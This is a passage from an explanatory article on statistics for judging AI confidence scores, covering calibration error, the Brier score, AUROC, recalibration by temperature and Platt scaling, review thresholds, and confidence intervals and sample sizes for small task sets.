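ECE is 0.19, so confidence is off by 19 percentage points on average. But it would be 0.15 with a single bin and 0.26 with a separate bin for each distinct confidence. Studies choose their bins differently, so their ECE values are only roughly comparable. Bins with few tasks also raise ECE, because the success rate over a few tasks rarely matches even perfectly calibrated confidence.

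Another weakness of ECE is that the constant forecast of 60% gets a perfect score of 0. The *Brier score* doesn't have this problem. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, with success coded as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. On average, stating the true chance of success for each task gives the best score. The confidences in the ten-task example have a Brier score of 0.221, slightly better than the constant forecast's 0.240. Halving them raises the score to 0.263, which is worse than the constant forecast's, even though the halved confidences have an AUROC of 0.729 and the constant forecast has one of 0.5.

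The Brier score combines calibration with something close to discrimination, and a little algebra separates them. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) credits the method to Murphy (1973), and *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out the steps. Take a group of tasks that all have confidence *p*, of which a share *q* succeed. Their average squared error is:

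q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term (p − q)² is the cost of miscalibration, and it disappears if confidence equals the success rate. The term q(1 − q) is the error that remains even then, because some tasks in the group succeed and others fail. Averaged over all groups, q(1 − q) equals s(1 − s) minus the average of (q − s)², where *s* is the success rate of the whole set. So:

Brier score = average of (p − q)² − average of (q − s)² + s(1 − s)

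In words, this is calibration error minus *resolution* plus outcome variance. Resolution is the part related to discrimination, and it is high when success rates differ a lot between groups with different confidences. Outcome variance depends only on the overall success rate, not on the AI's confidences.

The table applies this to three forecasters on the 100 tasks above. One states the true chances, one is overconfident, and one gives every task the same confidence.

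| Confidence on easier tasks | Confidence on harder tasks | AUROC | Calibration error | Resolution | Outcome variance | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.60 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 50% | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The overconfident forecaster ranks the tasks as well as the perfect one, but its calibration error is larger than its resolution, so anyone who took its numbers literally would do better with the constant forecast.

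Resolution is related to AUROC, but it ignores whether the tasks given higher confidence are the ones the AI succeeds at more often. An AI that gave 40% to the easier tasks and 60% to the harder ones would still have a resolution of 0.01, because the two groups have different success rates, but its AUROC would be 0.40. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) proposes a version of the split that gives no credit for a reversed ranking. It fits the best curve from confidence to success rate that never goes down, which also removes the need to choose bins. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026) points out that this fit can be too optimistic on small samples.

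A simulation in *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the three measures' results can differ for the same forecaster. It generated ten answers to each of 100,000 questions, whose chances of being answered correctly were spread evenly from 0 to 100%.

| Forecaster | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows whether each answer is right | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
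| Knows only each question's success chance | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| States 0 or 100% at random, using each question's chance | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Always states 50% | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The forecaster that knows each question's probability has an AUROC of 0.83, as Stern's formula predicts. The random forecaster has a respectable AUROC of 0.67, even though it always claims certainty and is wrong a third of the time.

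### Ranking and calibration in language models

Language models often rank their answers fairly well while being badly calibrated. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, tested five open-weight models on seven tasks. On the four tasks with fixed labels, confidence was the probability of the chosen label divided by the total probability of all allowed labels. On the other three, which covered school mathematics and trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". These are the averages over the seven tasks:

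| Model | Success rate | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 85.4% | 0.810 | 0.116 |
| Qwen3 4B | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| GLM4 9B | 77.3% | 0.792 | 0.111 |
| Gemma3 12B | 81.7% | 0.786 | 0.159 |
| Gemma3 4B | 72.1% | 0.749 | 0.256 |

The most extreme case was Gemma3 4B answering trivia questions without reference documents. Its AUROC was 0.775, but its confidence was off by 41 points on average.

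Confidences tended to bunch near 0 and near 1. Xie and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers and so pushes probability towards whichever answer gets a slightly higher reward. To test this, they trained Qwen3 4B further in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce correct answers, raised average AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879 and cut ECE from 0.163 to 0.034. More reinforcement learning barely changed AUROC, at 0.809, and lowered ECE to 0.135. Training on preferred and rejected answers worsened AUROC to 0.785 but improved ECE to 0.117.

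Supervised fine-tuning clearly helped, at least on the seven kinds of task that its training data covered. The case against reinforcement learning is weaker, because calibration didn't get worse with more reinforcement learning. Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECE to better accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy when a model is overconfident. Calibration can also improve while the ranking gets worse, as it did with preference training.

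*How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) argues that there is a persistent trade-off between a high AUROC and confidence that can be trusted as a probability. Its benchmark, RMCB, contains 347,496 reasoning traces (the written working plus the answer) from six open-weight models, covering medicine, finance, law, mathematics and general reasoning. The paper compares more than ten ways to predict from a trace whether its answer was right. The trained predictors learned from 10,000 questions and were tested on questions from six other datasets.

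ETTIN, a text encoder that reads the whole trace, had the best AUROC (0.672), but the best ECE (0.148) came from ETTIN-HGA, which adds a layer that represents how the trace divides into steps.

This is weak evidence for a trade-off. ETTIN-HGA's AUROC was 0.670, only 0.002 below the best, while each method's AUROC typically varied by 0.03 or 0.04 between the six models. The models' own stated confidence did badly on both measures, with the worst ECE (0.279) and nearly the worst AUROC (0.603). More usefully, when they tuned predictors for AUROC alone in their early experiments, calibration was often very poor, so they switched to a mixture of 60% AUROC and 40% ECE. That makes sense, because getting the scale right does not raise a predictor's AUROC.

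Calibration can also stay as good while the ranking gets worse. Jev is a commercial *decision model*, which chooses from a list of options and returns a probability for each. In *Does System One Transfer?*, Fadli, Rusdah and colleagues (2026) had Jev label sentiment and emotion in Indonesian and in regional languages of Indonesia. Its ECE was no higher on the regional languages than on Indonesian, but it was worse at ranking its errors in all three datasets. They measured ranking by the average error rate among the most confident answers, which also rises when a model makes more mistakes overall. Some of the decline may therefore reflect lower accuracy.

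### What recalibration can repair

Recalibration uses tasks with known outcomes to replace each confidence with a more realistic one. The common methods work with odds. A confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, and the logarithm of the odds is called the log-odds.

*Temperature scaling* divides the log-odds of each confidence by a number T, the temperature. If T is 2, the odds become their square root, so 9 to 1 (90%) becomes 3 to 1 (75%). Temperatures above 1 move confidences towards 50%, and temperatures below 1 move them towards 0% or 100%.

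*Platt scaling* multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds another, so it can also shift all confidences up or down. The overconfident forecaster in the 100-task example needs such a shift because its 50% should be 40%, and temperature scaling always leaves 50% unchanged. Multiplying its log-odds by 0.37 and subtracting 0.41 turns 90% into 60% and 50% into 40%. The forecaster's Brier score falls from 0.29 to 0.24, and its AUROC stays at 0.60.

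Both methods are strictly increasing rescalings as long as the multiplier is positive, so they can't change the ranking. Recalibration can therefore correct the probabilities of a system that ranks its tasks well, but it can't help a system whose confidence is unrelated to which tasks it fails. A new prompt may change both the probabilities and their ranking. Kaddour and colleagues, for instance, got their best calibration by telling coding agents to look for bugs.

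Adjusting the temperature can change AUROC slightly when a model chooses from three or more options and the temperature applies to all their probabilities at once, because the adjustment can change which questions have the higher confidence. Suppose the options on one question have probabilities of 60%, 40% and 0%, and those on another have 56%, 22% and 22%. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 100%. The top option rises to 69% on the first question and 76% on the second, so the second question now has the higher confidence.

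In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom (2026) measured how much a single temperature can correct a model's calibration. Brom compared Jev with several versions of Laya, an open-weight decision model. In each language, each model was given 2,000 requests to a voice assistant and had to pick the user's intention from five options. Brom fitted the temperatures on 1,000 requests and measured the results on the other 1,000. AUROC ranged from 0.80 to 0.96.

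| Model | Language | AUROC | ECE before | Temperature | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | English | 0.894 | 0.019 | none | |
| Laya typed-decisions | English | 0.884 | 0.232 | 0.40 | 0.022 |
| Laya multilingual | Portuguese | 0.825 | 0.110 | 1.77 | 0.045 |
| Laya typed-decisions, fine-tuned | Portuguese | 0.958 | 0.021 | 0.83 | 0.013 |

In English, Jev and Laya typed-decisions had almost the same AUROC, but Laya's ECE was 12 times as high. Laya was underconfident, and rescaling its probabilities with a single temperature fixed most of the problem. Jev's probabilities could not be corrected this way because the service rounds them to two decimals. In about three quarters of its answers, one option had a probability of exactly 1.00, and no temperature can separate answers with the same probabilities.

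We should test a recalibration on different outcomes from those used to fit it. In an extreme case, we could replace each confidence in the ten-task example with the success rate at that confidence, and ECE on those ten tasks would drop to 0. But because the task at 80% succeeded and the task at 75% failed, we would treat every future 80% as certain success and every future 75% as certain failure. A temperature is much harder to overfit because it is a single number, but we still need new outcomes to test whether it works.

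Those outcomes should also come from the kind of task the AI will face. After temperature scaling, Laya multilingual had an ECE of 0.045 across all the Portuguese requests but 0.312 on those about dates and times.

### Using one threshold

Someone who uses confidence to make a decision usually picks one threshold, while AUROC averages over all of them. A system with a lower AUROC can therefore be the better choice. Suppose Systems C and D each complete 50 of 100 tasks, with three levels of confidence:

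| Confidence | C: successes | C: failures | D: successes | D: failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20 | 0 | 16 | 4 |
| Medium | 18 | 22 | 29 | 11 |
| Low | 12 | 28 | 5 | 35 |

AUROC is 0.748 for C and 0.812 for D. But a team that skips review only for high-confidence work would accept 20 correct results out of 20 from C and 16 out of 20 from D. If the team also skipped review for medium-confidence work, D would be better, with 45 correct out of 60 compared with 38 for C. The ROC curves cross at a false positive rate of about 0.16, with C's curve higher below that rate and D's higher above it.

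The direct way to compare systems is by *accuracy among retained answers*, the share of answers at or above a chosen confidence threshold that are right. We also need to report how many answers each system kept, since almost any system looks good if it keeps only a few.

Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026) tested 13 decision models on 1,273 exam questions in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*. Clef and Mercury Decide both had an AUROC of 0.865, but among answers with at least 90% confidence, Clef got 3.4% wrong and Mercury Decide got 7.4% wrong.

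Solar Decide had a higher AUROC than Kev 4B, 0.811 against 0.784, but at a 90% threshold it got 10.8% of its retained answers wrong, against Kev's 3.0%. Kev kept only 199 answers, though, while Solar Decide kept 1,017, so we would have to keep the same number from each to find out which model ranks its best answers better. The result does show that the same threshold affects models differently. Calibration is part of the reason. Jev and Solar Decide both had a mean confidence of about 98% on their retained answers, but Jev got 98.3% of them right and Solar Decide 89.2%.

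AUROC is useful when nobody has chosen a threshold yet. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) uses it as a general guide to how well a model could decide which questions to answer, partly because it doesn't need calibrated confidences. But AUROC may give weight to thresholds nobody would use. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) cites a result by Hand (2009) that, for a calibrated model, AUROC is equivalent to an average loss over different decision costs, weighted by how often the model gives each score. Those weights come from the model and don't depend on how serious mistakes are for the user.

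If confidences are calibrated, the user can work out from the costs how confident the AI should be before it acts alone. If a wrong automatic action costs as much as ten human reviews, the threshold is 90%. Brom tried this on the Portuguese requests. With Jev, the 90% threshold cost the equivalent of 0.25 reviews per request, close to the 0.23 from a threshold tuned on known outcomes. With Laya multilingual before recalibration, it cost 0.99, almost the same as reviewing every request. Temperature scaling reduced this to 0.79.

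Poor calibration also makes a threshold hard to adjust. Xie and colleagues had Qwen3 4B look up documents for a trivia question whenever its confidence was below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 10% to 90% increased the share of questions with a lookup from 25% to only 31%, because few confidences lay between those thresholds. After supervised fine-tuning, the same change raised the share from 2% to 84%. With a threshold of 70%, the fine-tuned model looked up documents for 58% of the questions and got 95% of the accuracy gain from looking up documents for every question.

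A user who knows which past answers were correct can skip calibration and look for a confidence threshold that gives the accuracy they want. Taking the lowest threshold at which accuracy among retained answers reaches the target is the obvious method, and it is unreliable because that threshold often reaches the target by luck. Brom tested this method by treating 2,000 requests as the whole population, drawing thousands of samples from them, choosing a threshold on each sample, and checking it on all 2,000. Across 190 such tests, covering different models, languages and targets, the method failed in 147, meaning that it missed the target in clearly more than 5% of samples. In the main comparison, it missed in 39% to 53% of samples wherever the target was hard enough to matter.

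A stricter method, Learn then Test, met the target in all 190 cases. It starts from the highest threshold and lowers it only while a statistical test can rule out an accuracy below the target. It keeps fewer answers than the simple method. With Jev in Portuguese and a target of 99%, it kept 338 out of every 1,000, compared with 848. A high target also requires a lot of data. Under a similar rule in the audit, 58 retained answers with no errors are enough to support a target of 95%, but a target of 99% requires 298.

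Even a carefully chosen threshold may not work on different tasks. Brom set a threshold for Jev on English requests with a target of 95%, but the threshold met that target in only 8 of 51 other language and regional versions of the same test.

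## How far can AUROC be off when there are few tasks?

With ten tasks, a single result can change the conclusion. The ten-task example has an AUROC of 0.729. If the failure at confidence 90 had been a success, making seven successes and three failures, AUROC would be 18.5/21, or 0.881. If the success at 95 had been a failure instead, AUROC would be 13.5/25, or 0.540.

Luck can produce a perfect score. Suppose an AI fails one of ten tasks, and its confidence scores are all different and unrelated to success. The failed task is equally likely to have any of the ten ranks, so there is a one in ten chance that it has the lowest confidence, which makes AUROC 1.0.

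The AUROC from one set of tasks is an estimate of the *true AUROC*, the value we would get from an unlimited supply of similar tasks. The *standard error* measures how much the estimate typically varies from one set of tasks to another. The simplest 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it.

### Why 2,500 pairs are not 2,500 observations

An AI that completes 50 of 100 tasks gives us 2,500 pairs, each with one success and one failure. If these pairs were independent observations, an AUROC of 0.70 would have a standard error of only √(0.7 × 0.3 / 2,500), or 0.009.

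But every task appears in 50 of those pairs. If one failure happens to get a very high confidence, it loses nearly all 50 of its comparisons at once. The exact variance formula, which Hanley and McNeil take from earlier work by Bamber, accounts for this overlap. For *m* successes, *n* failures and a true AUROC of A, with no ties:

Variance = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / mn

The standard error is the square root of the variance. Q₁ is the chance that two random successes both have higher confidence than one random failure. Q₂ is the chance that one random success has higher confidence than two random failures.

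The first term, A(1 − A), is the variance of a single pair's score. The second term comes from pairs that share a failure. Each pair has *m* − 1 others with the same failure, and Q₁ − A² is the covariance between the scores of two such pairs. The third term is the equivalent for pairs that share a success, and pairs with no task in common add nothing to the variance.

We can estimate Q₁ and Q₂ from the confidences, but Hanley and McNeil found that they hardly need to be known. For several plausible shapes of the score distributions, the standard error depended almost entirely on A. They therefore suggest using the values for exponential distributions, which are simple and, for AUROCs of 0.8 or more, slightly cautious:

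Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A)

For an AUROC of 0.70 with 50 successes and 50 failures, Q₁ is 0.538, Q₂ is 0.576 and A² is 0.49. The three terms are 0.21, 2.37 and 4.24, and they add up to 6.82. Dividing by 2,500 gives a variance of 0.0027, so the standard error is 0.052, nearly six times the naive figure. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.60 to 0.80.

The overlapping pairs here give the same precision as about 77 separate pairs, each made of two new tasks. In Hanley and McNeil's example, the 109 CT scans made 2,958 pairs, and the standard error was 0.032, about what 100 separate pairs would give.

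The table applies the formula to other task sets in which half the tasks succeed. The last column shows where 95% of AUROCs would fall if the confidences were unrelated to success.

| Tasks | Standard error at 0.70 | 95% confidence interval around 0.70 | Standard error at 0.80 | Standard error at 0.90 | Range for useless confidences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.119 | 0.47 to 0.93 | 0.102 | 0.074 | 0.24 to 0.76 |
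| 50 | 0.074 | 0.55 to 0.85 | 0.063 | 0.046 | 0.34 to 0.66 |
| 100 | 0.052 | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.045 | 0.032 | 0.39 to 0.61 |
| 200 | 0.037 | 0.63 to 0.77 | 0.031 | 0.023 | 0.42 to 0.58 |
| 500 | 0.023 | 0.65 to 0.75 | 0.020 | 0.014 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.67 to 0.73 | 0.014 | 0.010 | 0.46 to 0.54 |

With 20 tasks, an AUROC of 0.70 could easily be due to chance. Halving the standard error takes about four times as many tasks. These figures are for equal numbers of successes and failures, and a lopsided set of the same size usually gives a less precise estimate.

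*The Fermi–Dirac distribution provides a calibrated probabilistic output for binary classifiers* (Kim, Arun and colleagues, 2021) derives another approximate variance formula. It assumes that the chance of success falls along an S-shaped curve from the top-ranked task to the bottom-ranked one, but it assumes nothing about the distribution of the scores.

Kottas and colleagues offer a shortcut for readers who know only the AUROC and the number of tasks N:

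Standard error = √[A(1 − A) / (0.75N − 1)]

This treats 100 tasks as 74 separate pairs, close to the 77 above, and gives a standard error of 0.053 for an AUROC of 0.70. It is useful for checking an AUROC published without a confidence interval, as long as successes and failures are about equally common.

### The DeLong method

The Hanley–McNeil approximation uses only the AUROC and the two counts. The most common alternative, from *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves* (DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson, 1988), uses the confidences themselves and makes no assumption about their distribution.

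The method starts from the totals in the table of pairs for the ten-task example. Dividing each success's total by 4 gives the share of failures it beats: 1, 0.875, 0.875, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.375. Dividing each failure's total by 6 gives the share of successes that beat it: 0.333, 0.667, 0.917 and 1. Both lists average 0.729, which is the AUROC. *Sampling variability of nonparametric estimates of the areas under receiver operating characteristic* (1997) uses the name "placements" for this approach.

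The more the placements vary, the more AUROC depends on which tasks happened to be in the set. The sample variance is 0.0589 for the six successes and 0.0897 for the four failures. Divide each by the number of tasks in its group and add the results:

0.0589/6 + 0.0897/4 = 0.0098 + 0.0224 = 0.0322

The standard error is the square root of the variance, 0.180. The Hanley–McNeil approximation gives 0.166. About 70% of the variance comes from the four failures.

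*Comparative assessment of three common algorithms for estimating the variance* (Cleves, 2002) compared the DeLong, Hanley–McNeil and Bamber methods on simulated scores, with 10 to 150 cases in each group and 5,000 runs per setting. For continuous scores and more than about 30 cases per group, the choice of method made little difference. In smaller samples, all three tended to underestimate the error in AUROC when the two groups' scores were far apart and AUROC was therefore high.

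Cleves also rounded the scores to four, six or eight levels, much like the few round numbers that language models tend to give. The Hanley–McNeil method then gave larger standard errors than the other two and usually overestimated the true error, partly because its formula assumes there are no ties. A tied pair always scores ½, so its score varies less than that of a pair that could score 0 or 1. DeLong's method accounts for ties, so it is the better choice for stated confidence.

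### Why the interval should be lopsided

For the ten tasks, 1.96 standard errors on each side of 0.729 gives a confidence interval from 0.38 to 1.08. The upper limit is impossible because AUROC cannot exceed 1. The error comes from making the interval symmetric, since an estimate can fall much further below a true AUROC near 1 than above it.

The *logit interval* fixes this by working with log-odds, which have no upper or lower limit. For the ten-task example:

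1. Convert AUROC to log-odds: the odds are 0.729/0.271 = 2.69, and their logarithm is 0.99.
2. Convert the standard error by dividing it by A(1 − A): 0.180/0.197 = 0.91.
3. Go 1.96 standard errors either way: 0.99 ± 1.78, or −0.79 to 2.77.
4. Convert both limits back to the AUROC scale: 0.31 to 0.94.

This interval is very wide, but it accurately reflects how little we can learn from ten tasks. The AI could be anywhere from somewhat worse than guessing to very good. With 100 tasks and an AUROC of 0.70, the conversion hardly matters, moving the interval only from 0.60–0.80 to 0.59–0.79.

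Kottas and colleagues tested how often different 95% intervals contain the true AUROC, which is called their *coverage*. They simulated 40, 100 or 200 cases, half in each group, with true AUROCs around 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and ran each setting 10,000 times. With 40 cases and a true AUROC of 0.9, the untransformed interval's coverage was only 89%, so it missed the true value about twice as often as it should. Its coverage reached about 95% only with 200 cases and a true AUROC of 0.7. The logit interval's coverage was about 95% with 100 or 200 cases, and up to 96% with 40. Coverage for their shortcut was 93% to 94% in small samples.

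Shu and Zou (2022) got similar results in *Revisiting sample size planning for receiver operating characteristic studies* when they combined the DeLong variance with the logit conversion. Coverage was close to 95% in all their simulations of a single AUROC, the smallest of which had 63 cases.

The two studies disagree about what happens when one group's scores are more spread out than the other's. This could easily happen with an AI that is nearly always sure when it succeeds but only sometimes sure when it fails. Kottas and colleagues found that coverage fell well below 95%, while Shu and Zou found no such problem even when one group's standard deviation was twice the other's. Shu and Zou's result is easier to explain, since the DeLong variance doesn't assume equal spread.

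### The bootstrap

The *bootstrap* finds the confidence interval by resampling instead of using the formula. You draw ten tasks at random from the original ten, putting each one back before the next draw, so some tasks appear more than once and others not at all. You then compute AUROC for this resample. After repeating this a few thousand times, you sort the results and cut off the lowest and highest 2.5%. The range of the remaining values is the 95% confidence interval. It can't go above 1, and ties need no special treatment.

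A bootstrap resample may contain no failures, in which case its AUROC is undefined. If 4 of 108 tasks are failures, this happens with probability (104/108)¹⁰⁸, or about 1.7%. Another 7% of resamples contain a single failure, so their AUROC depends on where that one failure ranks. If 1 of 10 tasks is a failure, 35% of resamples contain no failures.

Researchers can drop resamples on which AUROC can't be computed, as *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) does when a resample has no positive case. They can also resample successes and failures separately, which keeps the number of each fixed. *The information value of early career productivity in mathematics* uses this *stratified* bootstrap, with 2,000 resamples, to assess how well mathematicians' early publication rates predict their later ones.

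Neither choice adds information about failures, and with few tasks the bootstrap tends to understate the error. A resample can only contain failures we have already seen, so it can't show what a different failure would do. For the ten-task example, the stratified bootstrap gives a standard error of 0.165 with enough resamples, compared with 0.180 from DeLong. Drawing more resamples brings the estimate closer to 0.165, but it doesn't make up for having only four failures.

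### When separation is perfect

If every success has higher confidence than every failure, most of these methods fail. Every resample is also perfectly separated, so the bootstrap gives an interval from 1 to 1. All DeLong placements are 1, so their variance is zero. The logit interval is undefined because computing the odds would require dividing by zero. Perfect separation occurred in 14 of Kottas and colleagues' 10,000 runs with 40 cases and a true AUROC of 0.9, and it is much more common in smaller sets.

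System B gave 95% confidence to its four successes and 85% to its six failures, so its AUROC is 1, and a program may report a 95% confidence interval of 1.00 to 1.00. But under the exponential distributions behind the Hanley–McNeil approximation, a system with a true AUROC of 0.80 would separate four successes from six failures perfectly one time in seven, and a system with a true AUROC of 0.63 would do so about 2.5% of the time. A fairer interval for System B would therefore be 0.63 to 1.

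One version of Kottas and colleagues' shortcut adds a small correction of 1/(2N), so it does give an interval when AUROC is 1. For ten tasks, that interval would run from 0.95 to 1, which is far too narrow to trust.

### The permutation test

A *permutation test* only estimates how often useless confidences would do as well as the ones we observed. It works even when separation is perfect. We leave the confidences in place, shuffle the outcomes among the tasks many times, and recompute AUROC after each shuffle. The p-value is the share of shuffles with an AUROC at least as high as the real one.

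There are only 210 ways to choose which four of the ten tasks failed, so we can check them all. In 29 of them, AUROC is at least 0.729. The p-value is therefore 29/210, or 14%, so the example is weak evidence that the AI's confidence predicts success. For System B, only one of the 210 arrangements puts all four successes at the top of the confidence ranking, so its p-value is 0.5%. Larger sets have too many arrangements to list, but a few thousand random shuffles of the outcomes are enough to estimate the p-value.

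The test is exact for small samples and handles ties correctly, but it can't show whether the true AUROC is 0.65 or 0.95. It also can't reach a low p-value if there are too few possible arrangements. With one failure among ten untied tasks, the lowest possible p-value is 10%, and reaching 5% with one failure requires at least 20 tasks.

For small sets, it makes sense to report both the logit interval and the permutation test. The test is still valid when separation is perfect, and readers can judge how strong that evidence is from the number of successes and failures.

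### Do the warnings about accuracy apply to AUROC?

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should not use normal approximations when evaluating language models on fewer than a few hundred items. These approximations rely on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results is roughly normally distributed.

Their main evidence concerns accuracy. They simulated 20,000 evaluations at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. If a model gets every question right, that interval shrinks to a single point. Bootstrap intervals also did badly. The Wilson interval, which uses a better formula for proportions, did well. So did Bayesian intervals, which start from a uniform prior (every accuracy equally likely) and update it with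 the results.

The criticism also applies to AUROC. Plain DeLong and bootstrap intervals also shrink to zero width when the estimated AUROC is 1. Kottas and colleagues found 89% coverage, which is worse than the 92.5% for accuracy, although their samples were smaller. But the cutoff of a few hundred seems too strict for the logit interval, which is also a normal approximation but worked well with 40 to 100 cases when successes and failures were balanced.

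Remedies such as the Wilson interval are harder to apply to AUROC, because the Wilson interval is for independent yes-or-no results and AUROC is an average over overlapping pairs. Kottas and colleagues tried it by treating each case as one result. Coverage was close to 95% for a true AUROC of 0.9 but dropped to 92% for lower ones. This may be because treating 100 tasks as 100 results exaggerates the precision more when AUROC is lower. By the Hanley–McNeil approximation, 100 tasks are equivalent to about 87 separate pairs at an AUROC of 0.9, but only 77 at 0.70.

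A Bayesian interval for AUROC needs a model of the confidences as well as the outcomes. Bowyer and colleagues show how this could work with the F1 score, which, like AUROC, isn't a simple average. They start with one imaginary case in each of the four cells of the table that compares predictions with outcomes, then add the real cases. The Bayesian intervals for F1 had about the right coverage, while bootstrap intervals were too narrow.

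For AUROC, the table would need two cells for every confidence value. A model that uses eight values would start with 16 imaginary tasks, spread evenly across the cells, and these would pull AUROC towards 0.5. With only 20 real tasks, the imaginary ones would have almost as much influence as the data. A better prior could reduce the problem, but the result would then depend on how the researcher chose it.

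### Planning the number of tasks

We can also use the same formulas to work out how many tasks to run. The table shows the number needed for a 95% confidence interval of a chosen width, based on the Hanley–McNeil approximation and assuming the AI succeeds at half the tasks.

| Expected AUROC | Width 0.20 (±0.10) | Width 0.10 (±0.05) | Width 0.04 (±0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 106 | 416 | 2,594 |
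| 0.80 | 78 | 302 | 1,880 |
| 0.90 | 42 | 158 | 978 |

The smaller numbers for high AUROCs need some caution. An AUROC of 0.90 ± 0.10 reaches the maximum of 1.00, so a symmetric interval doesn't describe the uncertainty well at that size. Planning for 0.90 is also risky, because the interval will be wider than planned if the AUROC turns out to be 0.70.

Even if the expected AUROC is correct, the estimate in any one study may fall below it. Shu and Zou therefore choose a sample size that gives a set chance, which they call *assurance*, that the lower limit of the confidence interval will be above a chosen minimum. Choosing the sample size from the interval's average width gives an assurance of only 50%. In one of their examples, the true AUROC is 0.90, and a study needs 412 cases to have an 80% chance of a lower limit above 0.85.

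Their formula gives the numbers of tasks below, assuming equally many successes and failures and normally distributed scores with the same spread in both groups.

| True AUROC | Lower limit should exceed | Tasks for 50% assurance | Tasks for 80% assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 130 | 264 |
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 34 | 68 |
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 122 | 248 |
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 100 | 204 |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 202 | 412 |

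A study of 68 tasks has a good chance of showing that an AI with a true AUROC of 0.70 does better than guessing. If the true AUROC is 0.60, the study needs 264 tasks to have the same chance.

### Confidence from a trained predictor

These plans assume that all the tasks are available for testing. But researchers who train a predictor of success, for example on a model's activations, also need tasks for training. When tasks are scarce, they often use cross-validation. They set a few tasks aside, train the predictor on the rest, use it to score the ones set aside, and repeat until every task has a score.

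*A comparison of AUC estimators in small-sample studies* (2009) finds that many standard forms of cross-validation are badly biased or highly variable when used to estimate AUROC. To see how the bias can arise, suppose a predictor learns only the success rate in its training data, and we test it on ten tasks, six of them successes, by holding out one task at a time. When we hold out a success, five of the remaining nine tasks are successes, so the predictor scores the held-out task 56%. When we hold out a failure, six of the nine are successes, so it scores the task 67%. Every failure therefore scores higher than every success, and AUROC is 0 instead of 0.5.

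The paper recommends leave-pair-out cross-validation, which sets aside one success and one failure together, trains a predictor on the rest, and checks which one gets the higher score. Both scores come from the same predictor, so the comparison is fair. In the simple case, every pair ties and AUROC is 0.5. The method requires training a predictor for every pair, so 24 times for the ten tasks and 2,500 times for 50 successes and 50 failures.

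### Tasks that resemble each other

All the standard errors above assume that the tasks are independent. But many benchmarks contain groups of related tasks, such as variants of one mathematics problem or bugs in one code repository, and each additional task in a group adds less information than an unrelated task would.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how accuracy scores vary when problems come from fewer sources. One benchmark, GSM-Symbolic, turns each school math problem into a template with many variants. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 templates, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points between draws. With ten variants from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time.

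A standard formula from survey research, the *design effect*, says how much grouping multiplies the variance. If each group has V tasks and the correlation between results in the same group is ρ:

Design effect = 1 + (V − 1)ρ

For GSM-Symbolic, ρ was about 0.74. With ten variants per template, the formula gives a design effect of 7.7, so 100 problems carry about as much information as 13 independent ones. Bugs in the same repository are much less alike than variants of the same template. On the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified, 40 tasks from two repositories carried about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random.

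The same problem should arise for AUROC, which Qiu didn't study, if related tasks tend to get similar confidences and outcomes. Ten failed variants of one high-confidence template could lower AUROC a lot, even though they reflect a single mistake.

The usual remedy is to bootstrap whole groups instead of single tasks, but this requires enough groups. In Qiu's tests, coverage was 85% with ten templates and 53% with two repositories. With one repository it was zero, because resampling a single group returns the same tasks every time. Qiu instead estimated ρ from earlier results and used the design effect to widen the ordinary interval. On the sets with few groups, this raised coverage for accuracy to 93–98%.

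## What happens when the AI succeeds, or fails, at almost everything?

When an AI system succeeds or fails at nearly every task in a benchmark, the AUROC estimate is less precise, and a given AUROC means something different for someone who acts on the system's confidences. The expected AUROC doesn't change, provided that the distribution of confidences within each outcome stays the same.

### What stays the same

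Suppose we replace each success in the ten-task example with ten successes at the same confidence. The AI now completes 60 tasks and fails four, so its success rate rises from 60% to 94%. AUROC is still 0.729 (175 points from 240 pairs), because each failure ranks below the same share of successes as before.

*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives a larger example. Two groups contain the same 100 positive cases, which make up 50% of one group and 5% of the other. The scores within each class have the same distribution in both groups, and AUROC is 0.934 in both.

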